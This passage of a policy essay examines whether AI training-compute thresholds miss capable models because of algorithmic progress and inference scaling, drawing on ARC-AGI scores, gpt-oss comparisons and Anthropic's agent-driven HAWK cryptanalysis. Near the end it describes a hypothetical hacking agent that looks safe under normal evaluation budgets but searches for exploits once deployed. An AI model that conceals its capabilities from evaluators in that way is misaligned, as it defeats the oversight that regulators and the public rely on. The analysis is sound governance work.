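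The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from elsewhere. Apart from the Transformer design with well-chosen settings, it says, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or around 30 percent a year. It attributes much of the fall in inference costs to distilling ever-better frontier models into small ones. That would be mildly reassuring for a regulator, because a distilled model needs a stronger model to learn from, and if the stronger model was above the threshold, somebody should already have examined the ability it passed on.

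The sixfold figure has another problem, which matters more for inference. A method that compares benchmark scores with training compute counts anything else that raises the scores as "software". If a reasoning model scores higher because it writes 50,000 tokens per problem, the estimate of algorithmic progress can include the effect of that extra inference.

### Separating post-training from inference

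Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. But these models have had more reinforcement learning than their predecessors and also write far more before they answer, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

In a made-up example, a model solves 30 percent of a set of problems using 2,000 tokens on each. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70 percent using 50,000. To see what caused the improvement, an evaluator has to fill in the other two cells:

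| | 2,000 tokens per problem | 50,000 tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 70% |

Reinforcement learning adds 10 points with the budget held at 2,000 tokens, and the larger budget adds 6 with the original parameters. The other 24 of the 40 points appear only when the model has both the training and the larger budget, because the training taught it to use a longer budget.

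This is why evaluators have to test models at equal inference budgets before attributing any gains to inference. Any difference that remains at equal budgets must come from training, and only the change from giving the same model a larger budget comes from inference. The budgets should be equal in FLOP, not just in tokens, because generating 50,000 tokens takes 10^16 FLOP with a model that has 100 billion active parameters but a fifth of that with one that has 20 billion. If a model makes several attempts, all of them count toward its budget. Studies that measure an exchange rate between training and inference depend on such comparisons.

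DeepSeek's technical report of January 2025 comes close to one. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 trained without worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, during reinforcement learning. Its answers also grew much longer, so the gain reflects both training and additional inference. DeepSeek then had the finished model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7 percent. The parameters were the same, so the last 15.7 points came from inference alone, using 64 times the compute.

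The AECI scores don't separate the effects of post-training and inference as cleanly. Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering, so its 7.6-point lead over 3.6 Sonnet probably comes from both better post-training and more inference. The smaller gain from 3.5 to 3.6 came before that feature and is more likely due to post-training.

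Pre-training loss is more useful for this purpose, despite its faults as a limit. A model predicts each token in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning first, so longer reasoning at test time can't lower the loss. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three Sonnet models up to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. More training compute could explain part of that fall. But compute could contribute only so much for any of these models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms and data are the most likely explanation for much of the rest.

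The relation between loss and the finished model's ability isn't steady either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an analysis by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but capability scores had not sped up as much. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

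Neither case therefore shows that inference per task alone can make a training threshold fail. R1 matched a model that reasoned in the same way, and Kaplan attributes the Claude results to algorithmic progress. Both models surely owe some of their abilities to long reasoning, but a rule that counted inference and ignored efficiency would still have missed them.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

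Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, anticipated much of this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She thought the thresholds governments had written were shortsighted and likely to fail.

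Hooker's evidence included small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, which had been released only months earlier and had more than twenty times as many parameters. The gap in training compute was smaller, because Meta trained its model on far more text. By the 6ND rule, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. Hooker also listed ways to improve a model that barely affect its training compute, such as giving it tools, letting it retrieve documents and having it reason step by step. OpenAI's o1, released after she wrote this, supported her point about step-by-step reasoning.

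The usual reply, which Heim and Koessler made the same year, is that a compute threshold can work as a first filter even if it is only loosely related to risk, provided that regulators lower it or add other criteria when it stops catching the models worth examining. Hooker's recommendations were partly compatible with this, since she suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

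The reply is sound, but it depends on regulators lowering the threshold. A tenfold cut, from 10^26 to the 10^25 that Anthropic recommends, would offset about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year, and DeepSeek-R1 would still fall below the new threshold. Regulators would need to make another such cut about a year later, unless they only want to track the most advanced models and those models keep using more compute.

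Lowering the US threshold to 10^25 FLOP would be less of a burden than it sounds. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much compute costs about $7 million, which many companies can afford. But the revenue test would exempt most of them from the heavier duties, and a start-up that crossed the threshold would mainly have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no revenue test. This is one reason why European governments and experts who want the 10^25 threshold updated worry about covering too many models, while Anthropic wants American states to lower their threshold to 10^25.

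In California, only the legislature can change the definition. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether and how to update it so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A FLOP count meets those criteria better than most alternatives, and the Claude figures give the department a strong reason to propose a lower threshold.

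New York will be slower. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the law, and its first annual report, which may recommend amendments, isn't due until January 2028. The act also has a section on rulemaking, but the legislature wrote 10^26 into the statute's definition, so changing it by regulation would invite a court challenge. No federal agency now has the updating power that the Commerce Department held under Biden's order. Of the authorities that currently oversee a threshold, only the European Commission clearly can change the number without new legislation.

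## o3 and gpt-oss: how far inference can replace training

Regulators can compensate for better algorithms by lowering a threshold. Inference is harder to deal with because whoever runs a model can add more of it after training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference on a task. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would match the performance of a model trained with ten times the American threshold.

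For this to happen, inference has to replace training at a good rate and keep doing so over a 10,000-fold range. Researchers roughly agree about the rate but know much less about where more inference stops improving performance.

### Ways to use more inference

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish sequential from parallel methods. In sequential scaling, the model works longer on a single attempt, either by writing a longer chain of thought or by revising its draft. The amount of text the model can handle at once limits this approach, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

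In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts and the system chooses between them. In "best-of-N", a program or another model scores N attempts and keeps the best. Majority voting, which DeepSeek used with its experimental R1 model, returns the most common answer. Tree search combines parallel and sequential scaling. It develops several partial solutions, scores them, and uses the remaining compute on the most promising, much as AlphaGo Zero did with lines of play.

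The trade-off between training and inference appeared in game-playing programs long before it appeared in language models. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second, using hand-written rules. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer, even though Go is more complex than chess, because its trained networks selected promising moves to examine.

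Repeated attempts are the easiest method to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1 percent, at least one correct answer has a 63 percent chance after 100 attempts and is almost certain after 1,000. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of problems that at least one attempt gets right. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that coverage often rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points.

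A made-up test shows how a steady rise like this can turn into a plateau. Suppose the problems fall into five equal groups. The model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 10 percent in the easiest group, then 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent, and it can never solve the problems in the fifth group. Its coverage would be:

| Attempts per problem | Problems with at least one right answer |
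|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |

Coverage rises by about 20 points with each tenfold increase in attempts from ten to 10,000, then levels off with almost no earlier sign of slowing. If more training made the model ten times as likely to solve each problem in the harder groups, coverage would rise about as much as it would with ten times the attempts. But only better training, or a better way of using the model, could help with the fifth group.

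### Why checking matters

Coverage is only useful to someone who can recognise the right answer. If a model writes 1,000 programs and one works, an automatic test can find it, but somebody would have to judge which of 1,000 business plans is excellent. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to help most in areas like mathematics and programming, where one can objectively verify a solution.

Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a vote among thousands of attempts will almost always be wrong, which is worse than a single attempt.

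An unreliable checker also creates a plateau. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will then be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in a thousand is right, 91 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that when results are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm, a developer could usefully increase inference compute by six orders of magnitude and reduce training compute by three. They thought few economically important tasks would qualify, but suggested hacking as a possible example. An attacker who has a copy of some software can try a million ways of breaking it without anyone noticing, and it's usually obvious when one works. Extra inference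 is therefore likely to be especially useful for one of the abilities that most worry regulators.

### o3 on ARC-AGI in December 2024

The best-known demonstration came from o3, OpenAI's second major reasoning model. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks by the researcher François Chollet. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Language models' scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024.

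ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of testing a preview of o3 at two settings. These are the figures for the 100 puzzles that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had kept private:

| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |
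| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize has since revised the costs using OpenAI's later price for o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Each sample used about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the larger budget allowed more attempts rather than longer ones. Using 170 times as many tokens cut the share of puzzles o3 failed from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, or about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in inference. The score was still rising at the largest budget anyone tried.

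ARC Prize argued that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute, so inference should not be credited with the whole jump from GPT-4o's 5 percent. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason, and had also trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Comparing the two settings isolates only the last 11.8 points, which came from inference alone.

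Ord argues that plateaus are moving further away because o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time. But o3 and o1-mini are different models with different training, so this doesn't show that either could improve over a 10,000-fold range. The measured range for o3 alone was 170-fold.

The preview was also a different version from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, as the company confirmed. The Decoder reports that the released model scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium. Because the versions differ, the gap between these scores and the preview's doesn't measure how much inference helped the preview.

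### Newer results on the same puzzles

DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a model from July 2026, has results at three effort levels on private puzzles from the original benchmark and from its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists them:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Maximum | 89.0% | 61.4% |

Going from low to maximum effort added 5 points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. Much of that difference arose because scores on the easier benchmark were already closer to 100 percent. On both benchmarks, the extra effort removed about 30 percent of the failures. A curve can therefore look flat because scores are near 100 percent, even though extra inference is still reducing failures.

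Nineteen months after the o3 preview, V4 Flash at maximum effort scored slightly higher on ARC-AGI-1, at two cents a puzzle instead of $4,560, or about 1/228,000 of the price. These prices don't measure FLOP. Two cents would have bought only 250 tokens at o3-pro's rate, so cheaper tokens must account for much of the fall. But V4 Flash also reached 84 percent at its lowest effort setting, which points to better training. Heavy inference revealed this ability less than two years before it became cheap.

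ARC Prize's annual contest supports this, because entrants must work within strict computing limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an open model, four Nvidia L4 processors and twelve hours. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs to solve each puzzle, then another agent inspected and revised their answers. The programs can be tested against the puzzle's example grids, since a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong.

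Frieder attributes the result to a combination of design, inference and training choices. The team compressed the model to fit the hardware, and one of its selected submissions used parameters trained further by reinforcement learning. So the result doesn't isolate the effect of inference scaling either, but it shows how much more a small inference budget can achieve with a well-designed system around the model.

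The newest benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares six effort levels in two "harnesses", the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The other, called Provider Adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The costs are for the whole test:

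| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, plausibly because more reasoning before each move prevents many wasted moves. An effort setting is therefore a poor measure of inference per task, and an evaluator has to measure a model's compute over the whole task.

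The harness mattered more than the effort level. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the other, which also cost less to run. OpenAI had reported a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once its reasoning carried over between requests. A plateau in scores can therefore reflect how people run a model rather than the limit of what it can do, and they can raise the scores without any training.

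### The exchange rate

The exchange rate is how many orders of magnitude of inference per task replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. At a rate of 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times the inference per task to perform as well, and at a rate of 2 it needs a hundred times.

Villalobos and Atkinson examined five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, including repeated attempts and chain of thought. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their conclusion that the tradeoff varies too much between techniques and domains for precise numbers. As a rule of thumb, they thought each technique could save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute by increasing the other by somewhat more than one order. Ruiloba Portilla summarises this as one to two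 orders of inference for about one of training.

Ord's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of extra inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. By that rule, 10,000 times the inference is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27.

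Ruiloba Portilla reports a rate of 1.4 from newer data, but the token counts in the post don't quite match. To score 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is a ratio of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. A rate of 1.4 would need a ratio of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens, so rounding can't explain the difference.

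The inference needed to save three orders of magnitude of training compute depends heavily on the rate:

| Exchange rate | Basis | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 3,000 times |
| 1.4 | Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 16,000 times |
| 2 | High end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range | 1,000,000 times |

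Ord's figure of 10,000 is well inside this range and close to the result at 1.4. If the exchange rate held over three orders of magnitude of training, Ord's example would be about right. The rate therefore doesn't weaken Ord's argument, although Ruiloba Portilla thinks the new data weaken it slightly.

That much inference would also be affordable on a single important task. Suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters took 10^24 FLOP to train and normally writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem. Writing 10,000 times as many, or 10 million tokens, would take 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the training compute. The o3 preview used nearly six times that many tokens on each puzzle at its larger setting. At 50 cents per million tokens, the 10 million would cost $5.

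### How reliable is 1.4?

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord's rule draws partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it doesn't independently confirm their range, and they wrote before reasoning models existed. Ruiloba Portilla's rate rests on new data, but the method has several weaknesses.

The analysis took test runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and sorted them into bands of training compute and tokens used. It averaged the ten best scores in each combination and drew a line through the averages for each training band. The exchange rate comes from comparing the points where two of those lines reach a score of 70 percent.

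Each such line combines runs from different models. The runs that used few tokens may come from older models that answer at once, and those that used many from models trained to reason, so training may vary along the line as well as inference. Comparing the lines has a similar problem, because models with more training compute also tend to be newer and to have better algorithms and data. The calculation therefore can't show how well a given model would do with 14 or 25 times as many tokens.

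The training bands are also wide, each covering half an order of magnitude. Models in two bands whose lower edges are ten times apart could therefore differ in training compute by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 30. With the same token counts, the exchange rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3. For most closed models, the training compute is also an estimate.

The rate also counts tokens, not FLOP, and a model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, so it needs fewer FLOP per token. If both models had the size that gives the lowest loss for their training compute, the smaller one would have about a third of the parameters. It would use 14.4 times the tokens but only about 4.6 times the FLOP, for an exchange rate of 0.7. Real models often have other sizes, but counting tokens will usually understate how well inference can substitute for training.

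The tests cover little beyond science, mathematics and long documents. Ruiloba Portilla also compares models on a test of reasoning over long texts. Those trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as those in the next band up, a rate of about 1. So 1.4 is best treated as a rough middle value for a few kinds of question. All of these measurements span only about one order of magnitude of training compute, while Ord's example needs three.

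### gpt-oss: two models from the same family

A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released together. Because they have the same developer and release date, differences in algorithms should matter much less than in an industry-wide average.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 21 billion | 117 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
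| Estimated training compute | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

The larger model took nine times as much compute to train but uses only 1.4 times as much per token, so token counts are a reasonable stand-in for FLOP here. Both models are below the EU's threshold.

The training figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for the larger model looks high. By the 6ND rule, 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP would mean about 160 trillion training tokens, more than ten times what Meta used for Llama 3. Reinforcement learning could account for some of that compute, but the estimate is still uncertain, and so is the ninefold ratio.

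Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. Both models usually improved with more tokens, but the size of the gain depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, which consists of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more.

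The larger model's advantage per token tends to be greater on harder benchmarks, though the pattern isn't exact. Ruiloba Portilla suggests this may be because the smaller model can score well on easier problems without further scaling. The pattern also fits the idea that a model needs some minimum chance of success before more attempts or longer reasoning can help.

If this holds more widely, it supports training-compute thresholds, because extra inference would widen the gap between small and large models on hard tasks. In the paper's conclusion, Ruiloba Portilla describes inference as replacing training most effectively on harder tasks, but the SciCode result suggests the opposite. If a large model gains more from each extra token, a small one can't catch up by using the same number of extra tokens. It would need a much bigger increase, and might plateau first.

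The 5.15 figure has two limitations, though. Ruiloba Portilla calculated each model's rate of improvement from only two settings, low and high effort, so the comparison can't show where either model levels off. The ratio could also be large because the smaller model improved little. With ten times the tokens, gains of one point for the smaller model and five for the larger would give about the same ratio as gains of six and thirty.

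### Does the plateau come first?

Ruiloba Portilla's strongest evidence against Ord's example is that performance levelled off in every half-year release period. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not score best. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also notes that a model's score typically approaches a limit as its reasoning time increases.

However, the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown, which supports Ord's claim that developers are finding ways to use more inference before reaching a plateau. The long-document test was the main exception. The rate of improvement before the peak showed no consistent trend, so newer models seem to benefit from extra inference for longer without gaining more from each increase.

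These peaks have the same weakness as the exchange rate, since they come from comparing different models. A badly trained model that rambles will use many tokens and score poorly, but a better one might keep improving past that point. Some of the levelling-off may also come from tests on which the best models had little left to gain.

The biggest omission is repeated sampling. Ruiloba Portilla studied single runs and says that repeated attempts, filtered for quality, need further study. These methods brought o3's use to 57 million tokens a puzzle, and Brown found that they steadily raised coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, over four orders of magnitude. Brown's result applies in full only when someone can pick out the right answer. For tasks where that is possible, the peaks in Ruiloba Portilla's data are a poor guide to how much inference a determined user could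 apply, and the same is true for teams of agents with large budgets.

There is less evidence that the gains add up to three orders of magnitude of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning models did as well on three science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. That is a gain of one order of magnitude, and it includes the effect of training the models to reason. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could save two or three orders in general, with three possible where answers are easy to check. Ord's example is therefore optimistic for most tasks but plausible for some with checkable answers. Nobody has tested it directly by comparing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference with a model trained with 10^27 FLOP across many tasks.

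A small model doesn't need a 10,000-fold increase to cause trouble for a threshold, however. If a model took C FLOP to train, can make good use of R extra orders of magnitude of inference before its plateau, and has an exchange rate of x, it will perform like a model trained with

C × 10^(R/x)

FLOP. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and an exchange rate of 1.4, this gives:

| Useful increase in inference | Performs like a model trained with |
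|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 times | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 times | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |

A model trained with a tenth of the compute at the EU's threshold would need 25 times its usual inference to match a model at that threshold, and about 630 times to match one at the American threshold. Even if the gains from extra inference plateaued after two orders of magnitude, well short of Ord's four, it could still match a model above the EU's threshold that used its usual amount of inference.

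The calculation assumes that the larger model uses only its normal amount of inference. Its users can increase theirs too, and may gain more from doing so, based on the gpt-oss evidence. Ord accepts this and expects the most capable models to remain those that rely on a lot of compute. A training-compute threshold can therefore still be a fair way to find the most advanced models. It is less suited to finding every model that can do a particular dangerous task, because a smaller model may be able to do it with a larger inference budget, even if a bigger model could do it more cheaply.

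## The HAWK attack: a large inference budget spent on one problem

In 2026 Anthropic spent about $100,000 on inference for a single cryptography problem. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK in about 60 hours. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack.

A digital signature lets a browser check, for example, that it is connected to the real website. In 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers for new signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. HAWK, one of the candidates, had survived two years of expert review but was not yet in use.

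Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so a user would need keys twice as long to be as safe as before. The estimated work of recovering a secret key fell by different amounts for the three sizes. The first row comes from Anthropic and the other two from *Beyond LWE* (2026), a paper on post-quantum cryptography:

| Version | Steps needed before | Steps needed after |
|---|---|---|
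| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The exponents fell by 28 to 41 percent. A single server can now recover a HAWK-256 key in hours, but the larger sizes are still impractical to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published.

### How the agents worked

Several copies of the model worked as agents in an isolated computing environment with access to mathematical software and published research. They reviewed the literature at length, then reasoned about possible attacks and tested them. Two agents worked on the idea that succeeded. One gave up on it too early, as a single agent working alone might have, but the other found a way to exploit it. After exchanging messages, both concluded that the attack worked.

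The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Anthropic says the human contribution was mostly project management, such as suggesting how the agents could keep track of their ideas. The withdrawal is good evidence that the attack is real. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how independently the model worked, because the account comes from the company that sells the model.

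In a second project that cost about the same, Mythos Preview found a way to speed up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack is still far too slow to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the agents had written a program that carried it out from start to finish.

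### An estimate of the computation

Anthropic reports the HAWK work in dollars and hours, not FLOP, and the size of Mythos Preview isn't public, so this calculation is only an illustration. At an assumed flat price of $25 per million tokens, $100,000 buys 4 billion tokens. Processing them would take 8 × 10^20 FLOP with the reference model, which has 100 billion active parameters, and 8 × 10^21 FLOP with a model that has a trillion. The larger figure is 0.08 percent of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

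The actual price depends on the type of token. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Agents reread the same material at every step, but the provider can store ("cache") the intermediate results instead of computing them again. Anthropic normally charges a tenth of the input price for cached tokens, which would be $2.50 per million for Mythos Preview.

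Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a clue to how much of an agent's bill goes on cached tokens. Cutting their price by 75 percent saved up to about 45 percent on highly agentic work, so they must have made up about 60 percent of the cost. Suppose the HAWK bill had the same share, and the rest was split evenly between new input and output:

- $60,000 of cached input is 24 billion tokens
- $20,000 of new input is 0.8 billion tokens
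- $20,000 of output is 0.16 billion tokens

The total is about 25 billion tokens, but the chips process only about 1 billion of them afresh.

| Assumption | Tokens counted | FLOP, reference model | FLOP, trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price of $25 per million | 4 billion | 8 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^21 |
| Output only, at $125 per million | 0.8 billion | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
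| Agent's mix, without cached tokens | 1 billion | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Agent's mix, cached tokens counted in full | 25 billion | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^22 |

The last row overstates the computation because it counts stored results as if the chips had recomputed them. The row above it is somewhat too low because each new token still has to be compared with everything in the context, which could double the figure or more when contexts are long. Even the highest figure in the table is 0.5 percent of 10^25.

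Two reported figures allow a rough check on the token counts. Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a 100-million-token test run with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about $80. Mythos Preview's price per token was five times as high, so the same run would cost about $400, and $100,000 would buy 25 billion tokens. That matches the assumed mix. The AES project fits less well, because Anthropic says the model wrote a billion output tokens, which would cost $125,000 at the list price before any input. The $100,000 is evidently a loose figure, and the share of output can be much higher than assumed here. A billion output tokens would still take only 2 × 10^20 FLOP with the reference model.

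### Too small to see in a cumulative count

If the reference model serves 100 billion tokens a day, it serves 4 billion in just under an hour. A regulator who added up all of a model's inference would see the HAWK project as an hour of ordinary traffic.

Suppose a law imposed extra duties once a model's total inference reached 10^24 FLOP. The reference model would reach that limit after fifty days of answering customers. A company that used the model only for projects like this one, at 8 × 10^20 FLOP each, would reach it only after 1,250 projects. Lowering the limit to cover a single project wouldn't help, because any commercial model with as much traffic as the reference model would cross it within an hour of release.

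Carbon accounting would be no better at identifying the attack. Its 8 × 10^20 FLOP would use about 2.2 megawatt-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed and drawing about a kilowatt each, including cooling. That is as much electricity as nine million median Gemini prompts use, and about 1/140,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

None of this proves that the inference budget made the difference, because Anthropic's report includes no comparison with a smaller budget or with a weaker model given the same budget. According to the report, language models couldn't attack even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, which suggests that training was essential. Mythos Preview may have been above the EU's threshold, so HAWK isn't a case of a dangerous model falling below a training-compute threshold. It does give an idea of how little computation, by the standards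 of these laws, a serious research project can take once a capable model exists.

### Can one task use more computation than training?

Caparelli Piochi argues that an agent can make hundreds of model calls on a task, each with long reasoning, and that "aggregate inference compute can far exceed the underlying model's training budget." The quoted claim is true of a popular agent's work for all its users combined, but it is very unlikely to be true of a single task.

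With the reference model, 500 calls of 50,000 tokens each would total 25 million tokens and use 5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the model's training compute. The HAWK project's 4 billion tokens would use about 1/11,000 of that training compute. To match its training, the model would have to process 45 trillion tokens on one problem, which would cost $180 million at $4 per million tokens and more than $1 billion at $25.

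Someone might one day pay that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the number of tokens agents need grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. According to a footnote in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, tasks that take a person a week use billions of tokens. If a week's work took 5 billion tokens and the trend stayed proportional, 45 trillion tokens would correspond to about 180 years of one person's work. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a trend measured on software and hacking tasks, so it gives only a sense of the scale.

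Caparelli Piochi's main example doesn't depend on the claim. It is a hacking agent built on a model below the threshold. The agent looks safe when evaluators give it a normal inference budget, but once deployed it can repeatedly search for weaknesses and test attacks. It could be dangerous while using a tiny fraction of the compute used to train its model. Comparing inference with training weakens the argument, because it suggests that a regulator could find these agents by looking for enormous compute totals.

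### 950 agents and an enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced another result from many agents working on one goal. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. The function of the new system is still unknown.

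According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, 950 agents worked for 21 hours. If each wrote 50 tokens a second without a break, together they would have produced about 3.6 billion tokens, which would take about 7 × 10^20 FLOP with the reference model. This estimate is also illustrative and leaves out whatever the agents read, but it is close to the flat-price estimate for HAWK.

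Each agent would have written under 4 million tokens, which looks unremarkable by itself. Measuring inference per call or per agent would miss nearly all of the inference used in the search. But the boundaries of a task are less clear here than with HAWK. If 950 customers had each asked an agent to look through part of a DNA database, the chips might have done the same work, and it would have counted as ordinary service. The search is one task because somebody set a common goal and collected the results.

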